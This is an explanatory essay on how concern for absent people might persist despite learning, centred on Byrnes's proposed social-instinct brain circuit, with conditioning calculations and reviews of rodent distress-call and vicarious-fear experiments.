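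The evidence on ageing does not support the first part of his answer. *Aging Is Associated With Multidirectional Changes in Social Cognition* (2022) studied adults aged 18 to 101. Affective empathy, an emotional response to other people's feelings, was higher in older participants up to early old age, then levelled off. Age accounted for only 9% of the variation. *Investigating adult age differences in real-life empathy, prosociality, and well-being* (2022) reports two laboratory studies in which older adults showed more concern than younger ones and shared other people's feelings to about the same degree, although findings elsewhere are mixed. Comparing age groups can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up at different times. Still, if adult empathy were spillover that experience slowly corrected, we would expect 70-year-olds to have much less of it than 20-year-olds.

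A flinch at someone else's pain may outlast the wish to help. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. In a later discussion he suggested two reasons why he hasn't unlearned this. He thinks the brain has perhaps 10,000 times as many neurons for judging whether a thought is good or bad as for deciding whether to cringe, so the cringe can't follow such fine distinctions. False alarms also do little harm. If a blow follows a flash in the corner of the eye 2% of the time, it is worth tensing every time, so the brain should correct itself only slightly when no blow comes. Neither reason applies to people who give up a great deal for someone else. If only the flinch survives, the newspaper reader is left with emotional contagion or personal distress, and may turn the page to get rid of it.

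An unlearned response can also return. A rat that freezes at a tone because shocks used to follow it will gradually stop once the shocks no longer come. According to *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (2023), the animal has generally formed a new memory that competes with the old one. The fear can return if the tone sounds in a different place, after a reminder such as a mild shock, or as time passes. So someone who has stopped reacting to reports of famine might react again after a month without news or after hearing a child cry, but that response would still depend on cues.

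### A calculation with two features

A small calculation shows what each side expects. It uses the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning. *How common is a common error term?* gives its rule as

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here Δ*V* is the change in the strength of one cue, α and β are learning rates, λ is the strength of response that the outcome supports, and Σ*V* is the combined prediction from all the cues present. The rule from the first section adjusted only one expectation, but in this version all the cues share a single prediction error.

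Suppose a child's predictor has two features. One is on whenever she believes that someone is suffering, and the other is on whenever the sufferer is in view. Their weights, *a* and *b*, start at 0. At first she encounters only suffering that she can see, and each time her innate reaction occurs at full strength, giving a target of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first case raises each weight to 0.2. The prediction is now 0.4, so the next error is 0.6, and each weight rises to 0.32. After ten cases each is about 0.497. The weights approach 0.5, half the target each, because the two features have always occurred together and the child has no way to tell which one matters.

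Now she hears about the suffering of someone she can't see. Only the first feature is on, so her response is 0.5. This is the spillover Millidge has in mind, here from seen suffering to unseen suffering.

If she learns from the unseen cases, and each counts as a target of 0, *a* falls to 0.4 after the first report and to about 0.05 after the tenth. *b* stays at 0.5 because nothing was in view. When she next sees someone crying, her prediction is too low, and repeated experience raises *a* to 0.25 and *b* to 0.75. Real crying revives her response to unseen suffering, but only to half its previous level. After another run of reports and another run of crying, *a* recovers only to 0.125. With enough experience of both kinds, *a* settles at 0 and *b* at 1. If the unseen cases cause no update, *a* stays at 0.5.

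| What the child learns from | Weight on "someone is suffering" | Weight on "in view" | Response to seen suffering | Response to unseen suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen cases only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then unseen cases with a target of 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then a long mixture of both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seen cases, with no update from unseen ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with three in-view features | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 1 | 0.25 |

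In the last row, the child notices the face, the voice and the tears as separate features. The credit is split four ways, so unseen suffering produces a response of only 0.25. Learning-rate gating, which lets a predictor update only in certain situations, would preserve that 0.25 just as well as it preserved the 0.5, because it maintains a response without setting its size.

Cues also don't have to get equal credit. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) describes a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and a strong smell. The squirrel learns mostly about the smell, and may walk past the tree in a season when it has no smell. If a crying face is four times as noticeable as the idea of suffering, the idea gets a weight of only 0.2.

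The order of learning matters even more. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking in rats. An animal that already predicts an outcome perfectly from one cue learns nothing about a second cue added later, because it has no prediction error to learn from. Babies hear crying long before they have any idea of suffering. If their predictor already relies entirely on the sound, it would learn nothing about the idea, and gating would have nothing to preserve.

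Real brains learn from far more than two features, and the Rescorla–Wagner model is only an approximation that doesn't represent time, for instance. But the way it splits credit between features seems realistic. In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes imagines a spider jumping out at someone from an old exercise bike in a basement. The person associates the scare partly with that bike, partly with the basement and partly with the lighting. A different bike in a gym then produces a reaction too weak to notice, and a few uneventful visits to the gym remove even that.

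### When the target is not zero

The calculation assumed that nothing follows when someone out of sight suffers. One commenter on Byrnes's post questioned this because, in a very social species whose young can't survive alone, other people's welfare often predicts one's own. For example, a child whose mother is ill may go hungry. If unseen suffering were followed by an average outcome of 0.3, the response would settle at 0.3 instead of 0, and no special circuit would be needed.

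Byrnes objected that people stop following childhood rules once the reasons for them are gone. He was not allowed to drive as a child, and when he was old enough he started without a second thought. By the same reasoning, someone who cared about his parents only because he depended on them should stop caring when he can support himself. The commenter answered that kindness is still rewarded in almost every setting, so the prediction of reward stays correct. But a response that lasted only because it was rewarded would not be concern. And while the answer may hold among friends and neighbours, it is hard to see how it applies to famine victims abroad, who will probably never learn that the reader exists, let alone return her kindness.

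The other way to get a target above 0 is for the reward function itself to react to suffering the person can't see. Byrnes explains this in *Social drives 1* by distinguishing generalisation downstream of the reward signal from generalisation upstream.

His example is again the spider that is nearby but out of view. With only downstream generalisation, the brain learns from the punishment signals that visible spiders set off, and expects another signal when it believes a spider is behind the sofa. No signal comes, so the expectation fades, as the child's did in the calculation when her unseen cases had a target of 0.

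With upstream generalisation, a learned predictor feeds into the reward function. The predictor has learned to associate the concept of a spider with the innate alarm. When the person comes to believe there is a spider behind the sofa, the predictor sets off the alarm, and the reward function issues a real punishment. The part of the brain that chooses actions had predicted this punishment, so there is no error to correct, and the person goes on avoiding the sofa. Byrnes says that people often get rewards from thoughts alone. Someone may puzzle over a remark for an hour, realise that it was a compliment, and feel pleased at that moment, although nothing new has happened.

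In the famine example, upstream generalisation would mean that the thought of hungry people itself produces a punishment signal. If the signal's strength is 0.5, the reader's brain learns to expect 0.5 and gets it every time. She then has a lasting reason to want the famine to end, although she could also escape the signal by thinking about something else.

But the upstream predictor is also learned. If it updates whenever the innate detector does not fire, each hidden spider and each distant famine will count as a false alarm. Its response will fall to zero, the punishment signal will stop, and everything that depended on that signal will fade. Upstream generalisation is therefore stable only if something stops the predictor from learning in these cases.

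In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain keeps using the predictor in all situations but updates it only in some. A simpler possibility is that the learning ends in childhood. Byrnes accepts that some animal learning works like this, such as the imprinting by which a young bird comes to follow its mother, but he argues that desires in general keep changing throughout life. An adult who tries something he used to like and finds it miserable and embarrassing may try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

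## A proposed brain circuit that keeps concern for the absent

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a brain circuit in which learning switches on and off to solve the unlearning problem. He revised the account in May 2026. The circuit connects innate parts of the brain with parts that learn. Byrnes calls the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas the Steering Subsystem. These areas contain genetically specified reactions and drives, including the reward function. The cortex, the amygdala and several other areas learn from experience, and the cortex holds the world model.

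Suppose Dan is at home when his friend Maria starts crying in his kitchen. A month later, her sister writes to tell him Maria is ill. If Byrnes is right, both her crying and the letter produce a punishment signal in Dan's brain, and a tenth letter could do so just as well as the first.

### Maria in the kitchen

The circuit begins with innate detectors for conspecifics (members of the same species). Almost all animals have innate ways of mating, fighting, parenting or huddling with their own kind, so Byrnes is confident that they can also detect one another innately. In humans, the detectors would respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and some kinds of touch. They would pick up only rough shapes and patterns of movement, so they would sometimes miss a person or respond to something that isn't one.

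These detectors register that a person is there, but not whether the person is suffering. Byrnes differs here from Blair, whose theory starts from an innate reaction to sad and fearful expressions. Byrnes doubts that innate responses to expressions explain much of social life, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But blind people still hear crying, so this doesn't rule out an innate reaction to the sound. In Byrnes's circuit, Maria's sobs matter at first only because they come from a human voice. Dan has learned what they mean. Heyes similarly argues that people learn to match expressions with feelings.

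When a detector fires, it sets off a brief, involuntary response that turns Dan's attention towards Maria and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. Byrnes called this response the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026, when he renamed it the social attention reflex to emphasize its similarity to a startle.

Interoception is the sense of the body's own state, such as pain, warmth or a racing heart. Dan's world model has concepts for these feelings. While he attends to his body, his sensations determine which concepts are active. When he attends to something else, other thoughts can activate them, just as someone at a bus stop can picture a beach. Dan is now thinking about Maria, and he learned from crying as a child that crying goes with misery, so his concept of misery becomes active even if he feels fine.

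The Steering Subsystem can't read this concept directly, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes's proposed solution is a short-term predictor, a learned component that uses thoughts to predict an innate signal a fraction of a second ahead. One such predictor, which he calls an interoceptive concept finder, has learned which of Dan's concepts go with his own displeasure. It now responds to the concept of misery that Maria's crying has activated. A gate lets its output through only while the social attention reflex is active, so the reward circuitry receives it as a sign that somebody else seems unhappy.

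Byrnes calls this readout a transient empathetic simulation, but he concedes that the name may overstate what is only a learned association between a person and a feeling. Dan doesn't have to imagine being Maria or catch her mood. The association could work even when the victim feels nothing, as with Batson's unconscious accident victim, whose visible injuries could still bring pain to Dan's mind. On this account, concern need not grow out of emotional contagion, though contagion may follow. Byrnes suggests in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that if the prediction is strong and lasts long enough, the observer's own state shifts to match it.

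Learning-rate gating keeps the concept finder accurate. Suppose Dan reads a novel whose hero is in a rage. His concept of rage is active, but he is at most slightly angry himself. If the concept finder learned from this mismatch, reading novels would gradually weaken the link between the concept and the real state. Comforting a miserable friend while in a good mood would weaken the link for misery in the same way. Byrnes therefore supposes that the concept finder's learning rate is zero unless Dan is attending to his own body, though it still produces output the rest of the time.

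### From the readout to reward

If Dan regards Maria as a friend, the readout produces a negative reward when she is unhappy and a positive one when she is happy. If he regards her as an enemy, the signs flip, and he enjoys her misery. The size of the reward depends on arousal, the brief jump in alertness when he recognises who is there, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes, for example, feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel.

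Byrnes draws all this as a diagram, but a simple product captures the main idea:

reward = *F* × *A* × *D*

*D* is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. *F* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *A* is arousal, from 0 to 1. If Maria seems miserable (−0.8), is a close friend (0.9) and causes moderate arousal in Dan (0.5), his reward is −0.36. If she had betrayed him and *F* were −0.9, the same misery and arousal would give him a reward of 0.36. The real relationship is probably more complicated, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

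Other social instincts set *F*, and experience contributes, so a person who often brings Dan good things will come to seem more like a friend. *F* can also flip within a second or two as Dan's attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. When a reader of *Social drives 1* asked how someone could pity a wounded enemy soldier, Byrnes answered that people can see the same person as an enemy at one moment and a friend at the next.

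The circuit also makes people want approval. When Maria looks up and meets Dan's eye, she is thinking about him when his reflex fires. Many of the readouts that shape what he wants will therefore concern how people feel about him. Byrnes calls these signals Approval Reward and those about a friend's welfare Sympathy Reward. The balance between them should depend on what sets off the reflex. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact, but hardly to people across the room, should end up caring more about being liked than about how others are doing. That person might be little affected by a letter about a friend who is ill in bed and thinking of nobody.

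### Maria's illness by letter

The letter contains no face or voice, so none of Dan's innate detectors responds to Maria. To explain why he reacts anyway, Byrnes adds another short-term predictor, which has learned to predict the social attention reflex. During years of evenings together, Dan's thoughts of Maria coincided with the reflex. When the letter brings her to mind, the predictor's output triggers the reflex.

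The remaining steps are the same as in the kitchen. Dan's attention shifts away from his own body for a moment, the idea of illness activates his concept of misery, and the concept finder signals that somebody seems unhappy. Because Maria is a friend, the reward function produces a punishment. The signal may be weaker than in the kitchen. Byrnes says seeing a spider generally causes a stronger reaction than expecting one, and the same may be true of a friend's distress.

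This account requires a prediction to cause the reaction it predicts. Byrnes explains how in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (revised 2024), using digestion as an example. An animal's brain learns to predict when it will need digestive enzymes. Most of the time, an innate circuit releases the predicted amount. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". If the animal starts eating without enough enzymes, the circuit overrides the prediction and releases more. It also overrides the prediction and stops the flow if enzymes have flowed for a long time and no food has come.

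The predictor learns mainly from overrides. While the innate circuit follows the predictor, the outcome equals the predictor's latest output, so there is no prediction error. A prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5 however often the animal makes it. If an override sets the outcome to 0, the prediction falls to 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.2.

Byrnes takes a human example from a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A drama teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away, which it suddenly did after about 15 minutes of terror. Burns came to enjoy working near the theatre ceiling. Byrnes supposes that the fear sustained itself until an innate circuit in the brainstem shut it down because nothing was happening. The shutdown would have counted as an error, so the predictor learned that heights were safe. Byrnes admits that this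 is speculation on top of speculation.

Even if he is right about the ladder, a reaction that triggers itself can still be unlearned. Dan might brood over the letter until some innate circuit calmed him down, and his brain might then learn not to trigger the reflex when he thinks of Maria. Dan's concern can last only if something prevents his brain from learning this.

### Learning only in company

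In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes proposes that the predictor of the social attention reflex learns only when an innate detector registers a face, a voice or a touch. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to any thought that resembles what it has learned. So when Dan is alone with a letter and no voice or face follows, the predictor doesn't unlearn its response.

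Imprinting would be a simpler case of the same mechanism. A gosling learns what its mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and may learn to follow a boot if it sees one instead. In Byrnes's sketch, the predictor then stops learning for good but keeps guiding the bird, whereas the human predictor would start learning again whenever somebody came into the room.

That difference makes it possible to compare gating with the simpler idea that social learning ends in childhood. In an experiment by Englis and colleagues, a short procedure changed how adults responded to another person's distress. This result fits a predictor that still learns when other people are present better than one that stopped learning years earlier. But the procedure may have changed some other part of the brain.

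To show how far concern can reach, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye and protect 100,000 people from HIV, so he would press it. The offers then get worse, and by the tenth day the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Byrnes says he would refuse, even though the aliens are too far away to ever affect him and nobody would ever know he had pressed it.

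The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they would not set off his innate detectors even if they stood next to him. If his rewards depended only on events he could observe, he would learn to keep pressing, because each press would bring a benefit and no penalty. In Byrnes's explanation, the thought of the aliens suffering is itself a penalty, as real to him as stubbing a toe. His predictor learned from humans, but it responds to the idea of someone suffering. Since no human detector is active when he thinks about the aliens, the predictor does not unlearn that response.

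The example shows what the circuit could do, but it is weak evidence that the circuit exists. Byrnes is reporting what he thinks he would do, and he might refuse on principle or for the sake of approval. In the discussion of *Social drives 1*, he says that a person who believes nobody will ever find out can still feel some of the reaction that goes with being found out.

Other people might press the button. One commenter estimated that at least 1–5% would keep pressing, and thought that the risk of getting caught restrains people more than social instinct does. Another noted that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day, and credited culture and deliberate reasoning for much of today's wider concern. Byrnes replied that indifference is the default and needs no special explanation, just as he doesn't care whether trees have an odd or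 even number of leaves. He uses human kindness only to show that such concern is possible, not that it is common. But if everyone has the circuit and not everyone cares about strangers, then upbringing and culture must have much to do with whom people care about.

The gating rule is incomplete. If the predictor updates only when a detector registers somebody, the correct answer is always that the reflex should fire. Suppose one feature is on whenever Dan thinks of a person, and another, such as being awake, is on all the time. As in the previous section's calculation, each feature would end up with a weight of 0.5, and Dan would have a half-strength social reaction to an empty room. To avoid this, the predictor also needs cases where the correct answer is 0, meaning that the reflex should not fire. These might come from moments when Dan is with someone but his mind wanders to the kettle and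 the reflex stops. The predictor could then learn to ignore kettles without ever learning from letters. Byrnes calls his statement of the rule oversimplified.

Gating also has to apply in two places for the letter to keep its effect. The 2026 text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains how it works in the concept finder, which links the idea of misery to real displeasure. The August 2025 post applies it to the predictor that lets a thought of Maria set off the reflex. If either kept learning from letters, Dan's reaction could fade. Yet Byrnes allows some predictors to learn when nothing happens, as when uneventful visits to a gym remove a faint fear of exercise bikes. He treats each predictor's learning rule as one that evolution could set in any way. This makes the theory flexible, but finding gating in one predictor would tell us little about another.

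### Five ways sympathy can fail

Even with perfect gating, Dan might read the letter and feel nothing. *Social drives 1* lists five ways this can happen, each of which corresponds to a step in the circuit:

1. He does not think about Maria. He puts the letter in a drawer, and nothing brings her to mind.
2. He thinks about her without reacting to her as a person, so the social attention reflex does not fire. This can happen when someone looks at a person's deformities instead of their face, or sees the person as a kind of machine.
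3. He sees her as an enemy, so her illness pleases him.
4. He sees her as unimportant. His arousal is low, and his sympathy is weaker but does not disappear.
5. He thinks that she is doing well when she isn't. The circuit responds to how she seems to feel, so a cheerful letter could hide a serious illness from it.

A famine report could fail in several of these ways at once. The figure of 200,000 might not bring any person to mind, and a distant country might seem to have little to do with the reader's life. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes calls a news story about an earthquake on the other side of the world very abstract. He thinks it has some connection to the innate reward signals but is "several steps removed" from them. So his circuit can respond to absent people, but he does not expect it to respond to all of them equally.

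People also have a motive to suppress their sympathy. Because the thought of Maria's illness is unpleasant, Dan can feel better by thinking about something else. He could also persuade himself that she brought it on herself, or that her sister is exaggerating. He can't just decide to believe that she is well, because Byrnes holds that the world model learns by predicting what will happen, not by adopting whichever belief feels best. But Dan can choose what to look at and which excuses to consider, and over time that may change what he believes.

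Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it. Anxiety can also pull their attention back to the problem, and love or a general interest in other people may keep it there.

The circuit can produce both concern and personal distress. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that has come to seem good or bad in itself because it was active just before a reward. If Dan feels relief when Maria recovers, he may come to want her to be well for its own sake, which is concern. He may instead respond to personal distress by learning to put letters away, if doing so is what brings him relief. The circuit is compatible with Batson's finding that concern led people to help even when forgetting the victim was easy. But Sympathy Reward alone does not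 guarantee that people will help, because forgetting would end the unpleasant signal with less effort.

### How much of the circuit is known

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his theory. He regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid", and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout of another person's feelings. He calls his account of how the circuit turns this readout into compassion or spite "much more new and speculative", and oversimplified at best. He is also more confident that most of the parts exist than about where they are in the brain.

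| Part of the circuit | Where Byrnes would look | His own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors for people | Midbrain areas that process sight and sound, including the superior colliculus | Sure that they exist, but not certain of the exact site for vision |
| Social attention reflex | Probably the hypothalamus | A guess |
| Predictor of that reflex | Amygdala, lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens | Has not tried to narrow it down |
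| Interoceptive concept finder | Perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, or the insula | "I really don't know" |
| Control of the learning rate | A blocked error signal, a chemical signal such as acetylcholine, or weaker activity in the cortex | Does not know which |
| Friend-or-enemy setting | Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the hypothalamus | Does not know where |
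| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem | Thinks it is the main controller |

Byrnes is still revising the details. The third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is dated 27 May 2026, and earlier that month he rewrote the middle of the argument to remove errors and what he calls "muddled thinking". The older text explained gating with the example of a spider interrupting a daydream about Taylor Swift, in which gating stops the brain from linking her with spiders. Byrnes still thinks the brain has to solve this problem, but he says his description of the example was poor and partly incorrect, and he replaced it with the concept finder. He also withdrew a guess about which part of the hypothalamus contains the reflex. A still earlier post, *Spatial attention as a tell for empathetic simulation*, tied the readout to where in space a person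 is attending, and he now calls that post wrong. The 2026 changes kept the friend-or-enemy setting and the role of arousal.

Marblestone, an outside commentator, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, but thinks that neuroscience supports its outline. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised circuits there. Other laboratories have found groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help control mating and the search for company after isolation. These findings make innate social circuits more plausible, but they do not show that any of these circuits reads out another animal's feelings.

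Songbirds provide a closer parallel to gating. When a young male practises alone, dopamine neurons signal how well each note matches the song he learned from a tutor. When he sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress those error signals, so he performs the song without revising it. Social context can therefore hold back learning while the brain still uses what it has learned. Byrnes's predictor of people would work the opposite way, learning only in company, and the songbird evidence doesn't show that humans use this kind of control for concern.

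Byrnes suggests that researchers locate one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and trace where its neurons send their signals. They could then study the targets one at a time as candidates for the social attention reflex. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which Byrnes thinks is years rather than decades away, would speed up the search. Marblestone expects that without a better map, testing such hypotheses would be "something of a fishing expedition".

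Byrnes has much less faith in psychological experiments. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several, including one that would compare performers' stage fright with how much they looked at their audience. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. Nervous performers might look more because eye contact causes the fear, or less because they are avoiding eye contact. He acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. Introspection doesn't help much either, because the theory depends on lapses of attention that last a fraction of a second and people rarely notice.

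Byrnes has made at least one testable prediction, which is that people with naturally weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He has not tested it, and he says it is not a strong prediction because many other things could affect the balance. One reader thought the theory implied that months without seeing a human face would destroy compassion, but Byrnes declined to predict this. Adults can understand memories from decades ago, so he thinks their concepts may stay stable for much longer than a few months.

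Evidence against the central claim would have to come from how the circuit learns. If researchers found the social attention reflex in an animal, they could record the signals that train its predictor. If the predictor kept updating when a reminder of an absent companion set off the reflex, and the response faded as a result, gating would not be protecting the response. A human study could give people many reports of distant suffering and see whether their reactions weakened. It would have to check that they were still paying attention and still saw the victims as important, because the proposed circuit already allows sympathy to fail when they don't. If their reactions faded anyway and stayed weak after a long break, Byrnes would need a different explanation for lasting concern.

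## Animal experiments on distress calls and helping

Researchers can control which cries a mouse or rat has heard, which animals it has lived with and whether anything has ever hurt it. This lets them test which parts of its response to a distress call are innate and which depend on experience. They can't separate the two in adult humans, who have heard cries for years.

### Mouse pups and the females that fetch them

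A mouse pup outside the nest gives calls too high for humans to hear, and its mother follows the sound and carries the pup back. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (2026) notes that mothers also approach a loudspeaker playing pup calls and fetch pups that aren't their own. Virgin females that have never lived with pups usually don't retrieve them reliably, but they can learn to after several days in a cage with a mother and her litter.

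Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, tested whether the hormone oxytocin speeds up this change. They put virgins that did not retrieve pups in with a mother and litter. Within 12 hours, 20 of 36 virgins injected with oxytocin had fetched at least one pup, compared with 6 of 27 injected with saline. In a third group, the researchers used light to make the animals' own oxytocin neurons fire, and 5 of 7 fetched a pup. Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during the tests, though it took longer. After six days, 9 of 19 given oxytocin had retrieved pups, compared with 2 of 16 given saline.

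The learning changed the left auditory cortex. Neurons there responded to pup calls about as strongly in experienced virgins as in mothers, but hardly at all in inexperienced virgins. All three groups responded similarly to pure tones. When the researchers temporarily silenced this area in 16 experienced animals, the animals retrieved 49% of pups, down from 97%. Silencing the right side made no clear difference, but the researchers tested this in only five animals.

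Blocking oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex did not reliably stop experienced female mice from retrieving pups. With one drug, retrieval fell from 96% to 80% in eight animals, which was not statistically significant. Marlin and colleagues suggest that the receptors matter when a female first begins to retrieve but not afterwards. This resembles the learning-rate gating in Byrnes's circuit, but he concludes in *On oxytocin-sensitive neurons in auditory cortex* that these neurons are not important for explaining human social instincts. The mice had also learned only to respond to a sound they could hear at the time.

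*Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior* (Schiavo et al., 2020) examines which pup calls inexperienced female mice respond to. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, females hurried to fetch crying pups even if they had never had any of their own, but those with little caregiving experience responded only to a narrow range of cries. The range widened as they lived with an experienced caregiver. The rhythm of the calls also seems to matter. In a conference abstract, Miehl, Song and colleagues describe neurons in inexperienced mice that respond selectively to one interval between calls, while the neurons that inhibit them respond to many. With experience, both kinds come to respond to the same intervals.

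NYU Langone's account makes retrieval sound more instinctive than Marlin's results do. This may be partly because Marlin and colleagues started only with virgins that did not retrieve pups. Both sets of results are compatible with an innate detector whose narrow range widens with experience. But the virgins were "inexperienced" only in that they had never cared for pups, and they may have heard their own littermates call.

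Virgin mice began retrieving pups earlier when they lived with a mother and pups than when they lived with pups alone. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* (2021) reports that pup calls alone did not activate the part of a virgin's hypothalamus that contains oxytocin neurons, but certain events in the shared cage did. These events happened when abandoned pups would be calling, so the virgin could hear the calls while oxytocin was acting on her auditory cortex. A commentary, *Oxytocin Neurons Are Essential in the Social Transmission of Maternal Behavior*, adds that mothers tried to keep the virgins in the nest.

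A few days' experience has a large effect. In *Knowledge About Sounds*, virgin females that had spent one day with pups picked one up only if they bumped into it. After five days of shared care, virgin females preferred artificial sounds resembling pup calls to other sounds, without any training. Mothers kept approaching such sounds without losing interest. The unlearning argument does not apply here, because these mothers were finding pups along the way, which kept rewarding their response.

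### Calls from other females' young

A guinea pig mother can recognise her own pups' calls, but she also responds to those of unfamiliar pups. In *Vocal mother-offspring communication in guinea pigs*, mothers with large litters stopped nursing and approached a loudspeaker that played separation calls, while mothers with small litters mostly stayed where they were. The researchers infer that a mother keeps track of her litter and doesn't respond when the caller can't be one of hers.

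The guinea pig researchers cite work in which mule deer mothers responded to the calls of white-tailed deer fawns played through a loudspeaker. Mothers of these species don't know exactly where their fawns are hiding, so it may be safer to defend the wrong fawn than to risk losing their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because females also approached the loudspeaker aggressively when their own fawn was with them.

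According to *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response*, the distress cries of young vertebrates tend to be high-pitched, loud and simple in structure, and a listener may ignore a cry if its pitch is too far outside the range of the listener's own species. A mule deer could therefore respond to a white-tailed fawn simply because it sounds enough like a mule deer fawn. She would not need a general idea of a young animal in danger, and her response would not extend to an animal that suffered silently.

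### Rats that freeze only after a shock

Adult rats in pain or danger often give long calls at about 22 kilohertz, above the range of human hearing. They don't have to learn these calls, so one might expect other rats to understand them without learning too.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*, tested this with male rats that lived in pairs. One rat in each pair, the sender, received ten electric foot shocks, each accompanied by a tone, so that the tone alone later made it freeze and call. The next day, the researchers put both rats in an unfamiliar box and played the tone for eight minutes. Each of the main groups had eight pairs.

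Partners that had never received a shock went on exploring while the sender froze and called beside them. One climbed over the sender and tried to burrow underneath it. Partners that had received three shocks while alone the day before froze along with the sender. They did not freeze when the sender had no fear of the tone, so they must have been reacting to the sender's fear rather than to the tone or the new box.

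In eight more partners, the researchers then damaged the part of the thalamus that passes sound to the forebrain. These rats still froze when they were shocked themselves, but hardly froze when the sender was shocked. They could still see and smell the sender, which suggests that previously shocked rats were responding to what they heard.

Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, obtained a similar result with females, using 11 to 15 rats per group. A witness could see, hear and smell a cagemate receiving five shocks on the other side of a perforated screen. Witnesses that had received shocks earlier, in a different box, froze significantly more than the others. They also spent more time close to the screen, which suggests that they were not just trying to get away from an unpleasant scene. But they may have been looking for comfort, since company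 can reduce a rat's fear.

The two teams disagree about which sound matters. Atsak and colleagues found that rats froze no more at recorded 22-kilohertz calls than at the same calls played at a much lower pitch. In a small follow-up, they played the whole recording, including the sounds humans can hear, and previously shocked rats froze more than unshocked ones. In *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats* (2016), most rats made no 22-kilohertz calls, yet fear still passed from one rat to another. In another experiment, however, rats that had received shocks froze at a recorded, unfamiliar 22-kilohertz call but not at a 50-kilohertz call, which rats give in pleasant situations. Unshocked rats froze at neither.

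### Learning from one's own calls

Kim and colleagues propose that rats learn to fear the distress call by hearing themselves make it, which they call auto-conditioning. The first shock makes a rat call, and another shock arrives while it is calling. Because the rat heard its own call just before feeling pain, the sound begins to trigger fear. When another rat makes the same sound the next day, the listener freezes. Heyes makes a similar suggestion about babies who hear their own crying.

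Two findings support the idea. Some rats began calling before their last shock, so a call could precede a shock. The next day they froze more at the sender than rats that had begun calling only after the last shock, though this comparison involved just eight animals. Kim and colleagues also numbed the sound pathway in seven rats during the shocks. These rats still froze and called, but the sound of their own calls could not reach the forebrain. The next day, with their hearing back to normal, they froze much less at the sender's calls than other shocked rats did.

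If auto-conditioning is correct, pain and calling would be innate, but a rat would have to learn to fear the sound of the call from its own pain. A rat that hears another's call might then freeze to protect itself, because the sound used to come before a shock, without any concern for the caller.

*Revisiting the autoconditioning hypothesis for acquired reactivity to ultrasonic alarm calls* (2018) tested auto-conditioning more directly and found evidence against it. The researchers cut a nerve to the voice box of some rats before giving them five shocks. These rats later froze at recorded calls as much as rats given a sham operation. Some rats could still call after the nerve was cut, and some of the sham-operated rats never called, so the researchers regrouped the rats by whether they had called during the shocks. The two new groups also froze about as much as each other.

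Rats may learn from a sound other than the 22-kilohertz call. Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023), in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, point out that rats also squeak when hurt. All 19 rats that received shocks squeaked at every shock, and in the ten that the researchers recorded, the squeaks came only while the shock lasted. The 22-kilohertz calls became more frequent about two seconds after a shock began. Squeaks therefore coincide with pain much more closely than 22-kilohertz calls do.

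When these rats later heard recorded squeaks, they froze more than a group of five rats that had never been shocked. But the shocked rats froze about as much at a scrambled version of the squeaks, which they could not have learned from their own voices. The only difference was that they called more in response to the real squeaks. The researchers then used pain too mild to make a rat squeak, and played a recorded squeak either at the same moment or at another time. Pairing the squeak with the pain did not increase the rats' later fear of squeaks. Packheiser and colleagues conclude that they could not separate auto-conditioning from sensitization, in which a shock leaves a rat more easily frightened by many things.

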